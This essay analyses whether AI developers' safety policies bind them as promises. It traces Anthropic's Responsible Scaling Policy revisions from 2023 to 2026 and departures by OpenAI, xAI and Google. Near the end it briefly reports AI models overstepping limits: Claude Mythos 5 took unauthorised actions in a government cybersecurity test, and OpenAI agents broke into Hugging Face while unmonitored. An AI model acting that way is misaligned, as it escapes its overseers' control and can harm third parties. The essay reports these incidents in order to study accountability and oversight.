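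On this theory, publicly expressing a resolution commits the speaker to act as if they had it, whether or not they do. Liberman concedes that the resulting obligation is fairly weak by itself. Other moral considerations, such as the harm a breach would do, can make it much stronger. This fits safety policies well, since a developer that has promised to hold back a dangerous model usually has strong reasons to do so besides the promise.

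T. M. Scanlon bases his principle of promising on the assurance that promises provide. The principle, given in full in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008), applies when one person deliberately leads another to expect something, knows that the other wants to be assured of it, aims to provide that assurance, and has good reason to think they have succeeded, and when both understand what is going on. The first person must then do what they said unless the other consents to their not doing it or there is some special justification. A developer that publishes a policy to reassure a worried public could meet most of these conditions. What it has assured people of depends on whether it led them to expect a particular safeguard or only whatever its current policy requires.

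Scanlon's account bases the obligation to keep a promise on the expectations the promise creates. It therefore seems to imply that people who have broken so many promises that nobody expects them to keep the next one owe less than reliable people do. Likewise, a developer could weaken its obligations by revising its policies so often that the public stopped believing them. These implications are hard to accept, which is a reason to think expectations are not the only source of the obligation.

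For Margaret Gilbert, a promise is a joint commitment. Each party openly expresses readiness to be jointly committed to a plan that one of them will carry out. After that, neither can ordinarily cancel the commitment alone. A policy that a company writes and posts by itself fits this account poorly, because no one else has expressed readiness to be committed. The commitments that companies made with governments at the Seoul summit fit it better, at least if the governments were parties and not just hosts.

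Collins and Lawford-Smith also use the normative power view to argue that groups can owe what individuals owe when they promise. On this view, people can create obligations for themselves simply by promising, and they have this power because it serves important interests. David Owens, for instance, thinks we often want authority over what someone else does, and a promise gives us that authority. Collins and Lawford-Smith argue that states, churches and companies also want authority over others and close relationships with them, so the practice of promising serves their interests too.

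It is less obvious that a company has interests of its own that matter morally, but the argument may not depend on them. If a developer promises me to test a model, I gain the same authority to insist on the test as if an individual had promised it, and I have at least as much interest in having that authority.

### Who could hold a company to a public policy

A promise normally has a promisee, who can insist on it or release the promisor. Safety policies rarely name one. The obvious candidate is the public, whom the safeguards protect, but it is unclear how the public could accept a policy. Stephen Darwall compares a promise to a gift, which the recipient can refuse, but most people never get the chance to refuse an AI developer's policy.

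Election promises raise a similar problem. Liberman suggests that voters accept a candidate's promises by electing them, either collectively or individually through their votes. If voters later change their minds, they can release the politician by organising a recall or declining to re-elect them. The public has no such procedure for releasing an AI developer from its commitments. Customers can stop paying, but that punishes the company more than it releases it, and many of the people a dangerous model could harm are not customers.

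Some narrower groups that have accepted the company's commitment are easier to identify, such as engineers who took a job because of the policy and governments that received the company's undertaking at a summit. Each could release the company from what it owes them, but an engineer could not release it from what it owes everyone else. An elected government has a better claim to accept a promise, or release the company from one, on behalf of its citizens, though not on behalf of people in other countries.

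A policy might also bind a company without having a promisee. Kyle Fruh, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, argues that oaths create obligations that are not owed to any particular person. A doctor's professional oath, for example, still binds the doctor if one patient waives it. If a developer's policy worked like an oath, nobody could release the developer from it, so it would be stricter than an ordinary promise. But people swear oaths solemnly, and usually know that they are giving up their freedom to reconsider. A company that publishes version 3 of a policy, with instructions for producing version 4, has hardly made that kind of commitment.

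### Whether a company is bound by a policy it can amend

If a company can change its policy whenever it likes, there is a simple argument that the policy does not bind it:

1. A requirement does not bind a company that can release itself from it at will.
2. A company that can amend its policy at will can release itself at will from every requirement in it.
3. So no requirement in the policy binds the company.

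Thomas Hobbes made the classic version of this argument in *Leviathan* to explain why a sovereign who can repeal the laws is not subject to them. He wrote that "he that can bind, can release", and concluded that someone bound only to himself is not bound. A board that can repeal its own policy is in a similar position.

Several philosophers have tried to defend promises to oneself against Hobbes's objection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Allen Habib and Janis Schaab accept that people can release themselves from such promises, but try to explain the difficulty away. Liberman argues that people cannot revoke some of these commitments, such as vows. Connie Rosati treats promises to oneself as the central case of promising, because we exercise our authority over ourselves in making them.

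A company can avoid this dispute by making its promise to someone else, who then has the power to release the company from it. The company can't cancel such a promise by editing a web page, just as I can't cancel a debt by tearing up my copy of the loan agreement. The second step of the argument therefore holds only if the promise was to last until the company amended the policy. A clear amendment clause usually has that effect.

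Even then, the conclusion is too strong. A company that undertakes to follow its policy until it publishes a new one breaks its word if it secretly skips a required test before then. It has to follow the policy or change it openly, which gives critics something to object to. But the company could still delete a safeguard and release the model the same day. Anthropic's amendment clause would allow that timing if the board had approved the change.

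#### Notice periods

Suppose the company must announce any change 90 days before it takes effect. It can no longer release itself at will from a requirement that applies to next week's launch, so the argument fails for those 90 days. The notice period must also cover changes to the notice clause, or the company could abolish the clause and then drop the safeguard without notice.

Whether giving notice is enough depends on what the company originally said. In one of Liberman's examples, you tell an elderly neighbour that you have resolved to mow his lawn. You then owe it to him either to mow it or to warn him in time that you won't. If you say you will mow it as long as he wants you to, a warning is probably no longer enough, because you have put the decision in his hands. But his landscaper, who overheard you, normally has no complaint if you warn her in time.

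By the same reasoning, a developer that has only announced a plan to test its models can drop the plan after giving fair warning, but one that has promised the tests needs to do more than warn people, unless the promise allowed it to withdraw with notice. A warning helps only people who can act on it. A business customer may be able to switch suppliers within 90 days, but someone whom an attacker might harm with the model has few ways to prepare.

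#### Conditional promises

A promise can have conditions and still bind. A promise to hold a picnic if the weather is good depends on something the promisor does not choose. A promise to hold a picnic "unless I change my mind" depends only on what the promisor wants, so it adds almost nothing to an ordinary intention. A safety policy that the company can amend without restriction is much like the second promise. A policy with a condition that depends on the company's judgment falls somewhere in between, because the company must judge honestly but no one checks its judgment.

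Conditions about rivals have a further problem, which follows from an argument Liberman attributes to Berislav Marušić. If the conditions on a promise exclude the most serious temptations, the promise involves too little commitment, but if they don't, it remains uncertain whether the promisor will keep it. For an AI developer, losing ground to a rival is likely to be among the most serious temptations. A promise to pause that lapses when a rival goes ahead may be sensible, but it gives the public no assurance in the situation where the developer will most want to continue.

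#### Reliance the company invited

Judith Jarvis Thomson understood a promise as an invitation to rely on someone, which means planning around what they will do, not just expecting it. Suppose a developer tells recruits that it will never train a model past a certain threshold without strong security, and some of them turn down other jobs as a result. The policy mentions the developer's power to amend it only near the end of a long document. Because the developer invited the recruits to rely on the safeguard itself, it cannot fairly claim that the amendment clause warned them. It owes them at least an early warning of any change, and perhaps more if they gave up something they cannot get back.

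If the recruiters had explained the amendment clause just as prominently, the recruits would have a much weaker complaint. This moral point does not depend on courts' rules about when reliance creates a legal claim. The argument from the power to amend is therefore sound only for a company that made this power plain and did not invite people to count on anything firmer.

### When a company never meant what it published

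A company may also publish a policy that it has no intention of following. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey holds that a group lies if it states something it believes to be false and intends to deceive others about it. Her main example, on Oxford University Press's blog, is a slightly fictionalised version of a real case. In it, every board member of the tobacco company Philip Morris believes that smoking is addictive and causes lung cancer, but because of the money at stake, they jointly accept the opposite as the company's official position and publish it in their advertising.

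Philip Morris's claim that smoking was safe looks like an obvious lie, but some theories of group belief imply that it wasn't one. Lackey notes in *Group Belief* that many philosophers think a group can believe something its members do not. If a group believes whatever its members jointly accept as its view, then Philip Morris believed that smoking was safe and was merely wrong. Lackey takes this as a reason to reject such theories.

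The example is also awkward for Pettit, but he can point out that an authorised declaration settles a company's attitudes only because its members are prepared to act on it. If Philip Morris had denied the danger in its advertisements but planned everything else on the assumption that smoking kills, we would have good reason to say the company believed that it did.

Suppose an AI developer's directors approve a policy of pausing dangerous models but privately agree that the company will never pause. They tell the launch team to ignore the policy and give nobody the authority to stop a release. The company does not intend to pause, so its announcement is a lie about what it intends. On Liberman's theory, it must still keep its word, because insincere promises bind as sincere ones do. Otherwise a company could escape a promise by proving that it had been dishonest all along. The company also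 could not object that it never promised to be truthful. Pettit argues that where everyone expects people and companies to speak truthfully, those who stay silent about this expectation count as having pledged to meet it.

It is usually hard to show that a company lied rather than changed its mind later. The best evidence dates from the time of publication, such as whether the company budgeted for the tests and left time for them in its launch schedule.

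A company can also be at fault without lying, if it sincerely intends to pause but expects to give in once a rival pulls ahead. Liberman distinguishes doubts about outside obstacles, such as a new law that makes the promised action impossible, from doubts about one's own resolve. People can promise in good faith despite the first kind if they are open about it. But if they seriously doubt their own resolve, they are either not committed enough or being unrealistic, and in both cases they should not promise. A developer in this position would do better to strengthen its resolve first, for example by giving someone outside the company the power to stop a release.

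### Reading the words of a policy

The wording of a policy gives some indication of which excuses the company has kept. The table classifies five typical phrases, using invented sentences.

| Sample clause | What kind of statement it is | What could excuse the company if it does otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| "We will test every model before release." | An avowal, or a pledge if the company offers it as an assurance | A change of mind, if it is only an avowal |
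| "We commit to testing every model before release." | A pledge | Impossibility or a more important obligation, but not a change of mind |
| "We plan to test every model before release." | An avowal | A change of mind, with timely warning |
| "We may revise this policy." | A reservation that limits the other statements | An amendment made by the stated procedure |
| "We will pause at this threshold unless others do not." | A conditional pledge, if the company offers it as an assurance | The fact that others did not pause |

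"We will" is the hardest to classify because English speakers use it for predictions, intentions and promises. In a document meant to reassure the public about severe risks, readers can reasonably take it as a pledge unless the company indicates otherwise. "We commit to" is clearer, but "we are committed to safety" expresses an attitude, as when we call someone committed to social justice, and doesn't pledge any particular action. "We will try to" can also mislead. Marušić objects to promising to try when success is entirely up to the promisor, because this makes a choice look like a matter of luck. A developer can promise to try to make a model safe, but if it has the staff and time to run a test, it should promise to run it.

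A company can also change the force of a phrase by adding another. If a developer writes "we commit to testing every model" and then "we may revise this policy", a careful reader should conclude that it has pledged to test only until further notice. If it also adds "unless others do not" and says that it will judge for itself what others are doing, even that limited pledge depends on its own assessment of its rivals.

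## Anthropic's pause commitment, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026. In the first version, it promised to stop building more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind, but it withdrew that promise in the fifth. Later in 2026 it slowed its own work twice, although its policy at the time did not require it to.

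### The promise of 2023

Version 1.0 took effect on 19 September 2023. Anthropic built it around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more capable. ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 was meant for models that could, for example, give real help with a biological weapon. Anthropic later said it had left ASL-4 and beyond largely undefined because safeguards for models several generations away were hard to specify.

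Under the scheme, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to comply with the safety procedures. Scaling here means training larger models with more computing power.

The promise had one exception. Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions substantially in a "situation of extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. It would do so only in consultation with governments, and would make its case in public as far as possible. An ordinary competitor with a better product and weaker safeguards would not have counted as such an emergency.

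Anthropic's pause commitment was a pledge, meaning that Anthropic gave up a change of mind as an excuse for breaking it. Anthropic used the word "commit", named the action and the condition, and published the document to reassure people about severe risks. But the document also let the board change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so the pledge held only as long as the board left the clause in place.

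Anthropic also treated the policy as a commitment it could fail to keep. In October 2024, it reviewed its first year under the policy and listed several shortfalls. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and the tests in one domain were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic would have had little reason to look for breaches if it had regarded the policy as a forecast. It judged that the lapses posed minimal risk and concluded, among other lessons, that its policies needed more flexibility. It lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six because, it said, the shorter interval led to rushed work.

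### Wider exceptions in 2024 and 2025

Version 2.0, of 15 October 2024, kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. It was stricter in one respect, because Anthropic now had to make a positive case that a model was still well short of a dangerous capability, and had to strengthen its safeguards if it was unsure.

A footnote, however, contained a much broader escape clause than the emergency exception of 2023. It covered any rival at the frontier and did not require Anthropic to consult a government first. If another developer passed or was about to pass a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it lowered them, it would also acknowledge the overall danger and press the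 US government to regulate.

Two smaller edits followed. In March 2025, with version 2.1, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below, saying that capability thresholds don't naturally group by level. The commitment had mattered to the original promise to pause, because a company can't pause for lack of ASL-4 safeguards until it has said which models need them.

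The other edit changed the ASL-3 security standard, which specifies the kinds of attacker Anthropic must be able to stop from stealing its model weights. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a foreign government, from this requirement. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), effective on 14 May, excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3.

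Anthropic justified the change by saying it was mainly worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model to make weapons. It thought this was more likely to result from a jailbreak, a trick that gets around a model's restrictions, than from theft by an employee. That may well be right, but the timing is awkward. Anthropic had little need to lower the standard that week unless it could not have met the older one, in which case the change spared it a delay that its own promise would have required.

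### The rewrite of February 2026

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating entry-level AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and relied on more subjective judgments than it would like. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy that contained the threshold.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ greatly for AI that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong argument that neither the developer's own staff nor users backed by a powerful state could use it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious security projects, keep and analyse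 logs of all critical development work, test its models' behaviour and publish the results. The plan does not require Anthropic to stop if it can't make the strong argument. Anthropic writes of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic still has a duty to delay in two situations, which an appendix describes. Both concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by the same threshold for automated research.

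- Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that strong argument. It must then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

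Version 2 treated doubt about a model as a reason for more safeguards, but the appendix leaves Anthropic free to continue when there is doubt about competitors, because neither duty applies without clear or strong evidence. Neither duty covers the most likely situation, in which several developers are close together and some are less careful than others.

Version 3.0 also added a requirement that both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust approve any risk report in which Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that rivals already impose similar risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can approve other risk reports themselves.

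### Anthropic's reasons

When Anthropic announced version 3.0, it said that parts of the original plan had worked. The policy had led it to build better filters against weapons-related requests, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar policies within months. Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but this had mostly not happened.

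One reason was that the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial, but its results were also ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. Meanwhile, the American government had come to prioritize competitiveness and growth.

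Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the highest requirements alone. It cited a report from the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to satisfy, but it thought this would violate the spirit of the policy.

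Anthropic's main argument was that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen and said it wanted to prepare for it.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in his own name. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He also argued that rigid terms distort judgments about risk. If a finding that a model is dangerous automatically triggers a ruinous pause, the people assessing the model, much like Moen's strategic voters, have a strong reason not to reach that finding.

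The claim about distorted judgment is the most persuasive of these because it would apply even to a company with no careless rivals. It also supports letting outsiders make the finding, which would remove much of the distortion while keeping the pause.

The claim that Anthropic had always warned people fits version 2 much better than version 1. Version 1, from 2023, mentioned a rogue state and an imminent catastrophe, and readers could not have inferred from it that Anthropic might continue because an ordinary competitor had.

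The point about impossible security standards is weaker than it seems, because Anthropic had promised to pause if it lacked the safeguards, and a company can always pause. Impossibility would have been a good excuse if Anthropic had promised to achieve ASL-5 security by a certain date. RAND's finding implies that the pause might have been very long, so Anthropic needed its other argument, that a long pause would do more harm than good. This may be correct, but it is a change of mind about whether to keep the promise, and a company that makes a pledge gives up the right to use a change of mind as an excuse. Anthropic was entitled to act on it only because the board had kept the power to amend.

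In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, welcomed the new public goals and risk reports as gains in transparency, but noted that they still relied largely on what Anthropic says about itself. It also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, GovAI thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it won't follow in practice. That seems right as a comparison between two kinds of policy a company could publish, but it leaves out people who had already acted on the old commitment.

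### What staff remarks can commit a company to

The critics were mainly concerned about people who had relied on Anthropic's staff describing the policy as binding. Oliver Habryka (who runs the discussion forum LessWrong), the LessWrong member aysja and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz all raised this objection.

A prominent example of how staff presented the pause commitment is Evan Hubinger's October 2023 essay "RSPs are pauses done right". Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the policy, argued that anyone who wants a pause must have some condition in mind for ending it, and should campaign to have that condition built into responsible scaling policies (RSPs). A reader who accepted this had a reason to campaign less for other kinds of pause.

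On Collins and Lawford-Smith's account, an essay like Hubinger's can't make a promise for the company. Anthropic's board approved the policy with an amendment clause, which staff remarks could not cancel. The board did not authorise a researcher to declare that the policy could never change, and Hubinger did not claim this in the essay's title.

Remarks by people who drafted a text are still evidence of what the company meant by its unclear parts. Staff remarks can also make the company responsible for a false impression, if its leaders know that staff are describing a commitment as firmer than it is and benefit from the misunderstanding. A chief executive's statement that a policy is binding is much harder to disown than a researcher's forum post saying the same, especially since Anthropic's chief executive is one of the two people who propose changes to the policy.

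There is some evidence that Anthropic's leaders knew about the effect. Karnofsky conceded that it had "been easy to get the impression" that the policy bound the company as Ulysses was bound to the mast. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) writes that many of Anthropic's thousands of recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, and that he asks new staff to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was. This shows that Anthropic expected and encouraged people to base career decisions on its safety practices. It does not establish that Anthropic recruited people by calling the pause commitment permanent, since Amodei does not mention that commitment.

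Anthropic owed at least an early warning to anyone who joined because recruiters or managers had presented the pause as fixed. It announced version 3.0 to the public on the day that version took effect.

### The amendment clause and the later versions

Anthropic's power to change the policy has itself hardly changed.

| Version | Who decides on changes | When Anthropic must publish them |
|---|---|---|
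| 1.0 (2023) | The board, after consulting the trust | Before implementing them |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (2024–2025) | The board, in consultation with the trust; the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose | Before they take effect |
| 3.0 to 3.4 (2026) | The same | Before they take effect or on the same day |

In the third version, Anthropic dropped the implied requirement to publish a change before it took effect. No version has included a waiting period or given the trust a veto over changes, but version 3.2, of April 2026, gave the trust power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

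The four revisions after February were smaller, but they repeatedly returned to automated research. In version 3.0, Anthropic's test for it was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) replaced this with a test that could be met in two ways. The first was that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second was that AI progress had become twice as fast as it would be without AI's help, and that it was plausible both that automation explained much of the doubling and that the trend "could lead to even greater acceleration".

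Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective on 8 July, made the second alternative harder to meet. Progress now also has to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate Anthropic had observed before AI contributed much, and further acceleration has to seem likely. Anthropic explained that it wanted the threshold to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that progress kept steady only by AI's help should not count. This distinction is reasonable, but the threshold determines when the appendix's duties to delay can apply, and Anthropic had rewritten it twice in just over four months while its models were approaching it.

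Version 3.1 also added that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" development or deployment even where the appendix does not require a pause. The company called this a clarification, since it had always been free to pause.

### Which clauses were pledges

Anthropic is inconsistent about how firm its own plans are. The policy's main table lists them under the heading "our plan as a company". In a footnote, Anthropic says that this column summarises "commitments", but in the introduction it describes the plans as what it expects to achieve. Readers therefore have to use the wording of each entry to judge how firm that plan is.

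| What Anthropic wrote | Versions | Kind of statement | What could excuse it for doing otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| It commits to pause if safeguards fall behind | 1.0 | Pledge, until amended | An extreme emergency or an amendment |
| It will not train or deploy models without adequate safeguards | 2.0–2.2 | Pledge, with an escape clause | A rival's dangerous conduct or an amendment |
| It will keep its weapons safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 | 3.0–3.4 | Pledge, until amended | An amendment |
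| It will publish a risk report every three to six months | 3.0–3.4 | Pledge, until amended | An amendment |
| It will delay if it is clearly ahead or all its rivals are safe | 3.0–3.4 | Conditional pledge | Lack of evidence about rivals, loss of its lead or an amendment |
| It intends its risk reports to be candid | 3.0–3.4 | Avowal | A change of mind |
| It sets public goals in its roadmap | 3.0–3.4 | Avowal | A change of mind, which it must disclose |
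| It would strongly consider pausing in other cases | 3.1–3.4 | Avowal | A change of mind |
| It expects to meet the industry standard on weapons | 3.0–3.4 | Avowed belief | Being wrong about the future |

As Pettit's account would predict for an authorised text, none of these merely reports what Anthropic intends. The last row comes closest to doing so, because it is a forecast and Anthropic adds that it can't make guarantees about attackers who keep adapting.

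Version 3 still contains pledges, but most concern what Anthropic will publish and who will review it. Anthropic no longer pledges to stop its work solely because a model has a dangerous capability.

### Risk reports and outside reviews

Anthropic published risk reports in February and August 2026, as it had pledged, and let outsiders examine parts of both. In the first, it argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any of its less capable models, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response. Anthropic had invited the review even though its policy did not require one at the time.

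Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that the trust had not used its new power to request an outside review and thought it should next time.

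The section on automated research was more contentious. Brinsa (2026) compared its public and private versions in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, it gave a central estimate of the speedup of just under two and thought this more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

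The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best guess, so it was not a lie. But it left out how close that guess was to the threshold and how uncertain Anthropic was about the number the threshold depends on. A reader of the public version would have thought the company was further from the threshold than its own staff did.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold. METR published an estimate of Anthropic's rate of progress on the same day. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that progress was roughly twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible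 range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for more than half of the acceleration.

Outsiders can check little of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers speed up. This is a legitimate worry, and METR could still publish its main conclusions. But the public has to trust METR about the finding, much as it previously had to trust Anthropic.

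Early in November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra thought it already had. Cotra works at METR but was not involved in the assessment and wrote in a personal capacity. On 10 November, Anthropic declared in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. The policy allows this because the threshold covers progress that Anthropic observes or expects.

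The declaration mainly affected publication. If Anthropic removes important information from a risk report on such models, it must now give at least one outside reviewer a nearly complete version. The duties to delay can also apply, but only if Anthropic has the required evidence about its competitors.

The result would probably have been different under version 2.2, which required safeguards stronger than ASL-3 for a model that could dramatically accelerate AI development. Without those safeguards, Anthropic would have had to pause, invoke its escape clause or amend the policy under public scrutiny. It had amended the policy nine months earlier, when the change could still be seen as a general reform.

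### Slowing down without having promised to

Anthropic has nevertheless held back several times since dropping the pause commitment. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company stopped training its unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July. In one of them, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government cybersecurity test. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called such pauses a good first step but wanted slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify, "not just ad hoc decisions".

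The roadmap also did what Anthropic had hoped. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October the company finished an automated system for finding weaknesses in its weapons filters, almost three months before its deadline. In the same month, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the company set a goal of producing a policy on the pace of AI development. Neither goal was a pledge, which supports Anthropic's view that a public target can get a large organisation to act even if the company is free to drop it, at least when the target does not conflict with a launch.

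On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and use the time to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. No incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into greater capabilities. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety measures could keep up.

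The policy did not require any of this. Anthropic had not said that it was clearly in the lead, or that all its competitors had strong safeguards, so neither duty to delay applied. It paused alone in November, although it had argued in February that a developer that does so may make the world less safe. The argument and the pause are compatible if a six-week delay reduces a company's lead only slightly and an open-ended one could eliminate it. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development in general "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

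Defenders of version 3.0 can reasonably point to the delay as evidence that Anthropic's concern for safety did not depend on the old promise. The delay also fits less well with the view that the company rewrote its policy only to remove obstacles. But Anthropic chose the date, length and conditions of the delay itself, after seeing what it would have to give up. The 2023 promise was meant to settle some of these terms before the company knew that.

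Amodei describes these measures as first steps that Anthropic hopes "to formalize over time". For now they are avowals by a chief executive speaking for the company. If Anthropic starts the training run in January with the security work half finished, it will have changed its plans, but nobody will be able to cite its policy as grounds for saying that it broke a promise.

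## Other AI developers that departed from what they had said

Anthropic dropped its pause commitment by amending its policy in public, before any model had forced it to pause. Other AI developers have departed from their statements in other ways, and how they did it affects whether they broke a promise. A company that acts against a rule still in its policy needs a good excuse. A company that changes the rule first may have wronged nobody, depending on what it had led people to expect. There are five kinds of departure:

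- Breach: the company acts against its policy while the text still stands.
- Revision before the trigger: the company changes a rule before the situation it covers arises.
- Waiver: the company sets the policy aside in one case and leaves the text in force.
- Silent lapse: the company stops doing what it said, without changing the text or telling anyone.
- Reinterpretation: the company keeps the words but acts on a weaker reading of them than most people would have expected.

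These can overlap, and a company and its critics often disagree about which one has happened.

### Breach while the text stands

Missed dates are the easiest breaches to establish, because nobody has to judge how dangerous a model is. In February 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft safety policy and said it planned to release a revised version within three months. It missed that date and published the revision in August. The delay may have done no harm, but xAI had picked the date itself, and finishing the document didn't require any new discoveries about AI. "We plan to" is normally an avowal, so xAI was free to change its mind about the date as long as it warned people in time.

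It is harder to show that a company broke a rule about safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without following the company's own framework.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 raises a similar question. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke in. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI needs safeguards against misalignment (a model doing harm that nobody asked for) before it deploys a model with High cyber capability on a large scale internally. It lists oversight of the model's actions as one possible safeguard.

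Whether the lack of monitoring broke this rule depends on whether the model had reached High and whether a test counts as large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI might also have been relying on other safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explained that the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments of its most advanced models and on major training runs, which it had considered the riskiest work. If that explanation is accurate, OpenAI misjudged where the danger was, which is a different fault from knowingly ignoring its framework.

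### Revision before the trigger

Google's AI Principles of 2018 listed applications the company would not pursue, including weapons. Google published the principles after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage. In February 2025 it removed the list. Two senior executives explained that there was now a global competition for AI leadership, and that democracies should lead AI development.

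OpenAI had made a similar change in January 2024, when it removed an explicit ban on military and warfare uses from its usage policies. It still prohibited customers from using its models to develop weapons or hurt people, and said that some national security work fitted its mission. The policies were rules for customers, so OpenAI had not strictly promised anything about its own conduct, but people could reasonably have inferred from the ban that it would not sell its models to armies.

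Neither rule was an if-then commitment. A flat ban first constrains a company when it wants to do what it has ruled out, and a company that removes the ban before then never breaks it. Someone who stayed at Google because of the weapons pledge could still complain that Google dropped it, even if Google never broke it.

Fortune noted that before OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it had said it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk. The revision allowed it to release a model with High capability if the safeguards were good enough. The old rule already accounted for safeguards, because it measured the risk that remained after they were in place, so the change was smaller than it sounds. The revision also added the escape clause that applies if rivals release dangerous models.

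OpenAI also stopped using the framework to assess whether models were dangerously persuasive. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that OpenAI's recent models had reached "medium" on persuasion, the highest level at which the old rule allowed a release. If a later model had reached the next level, OpenAI would have had to reduce the risk or hold the model back.

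OpenAI gave a different reason. It wanted the framework to cover only severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses, and it said persuasion did not meet its criteria. It said it would deal with persuasion by other means, such as restricting the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying. This division is reasonable, and the timing does not show that the reason was a pretext, but the change did remove a limit that OpenAI's models were approaching.

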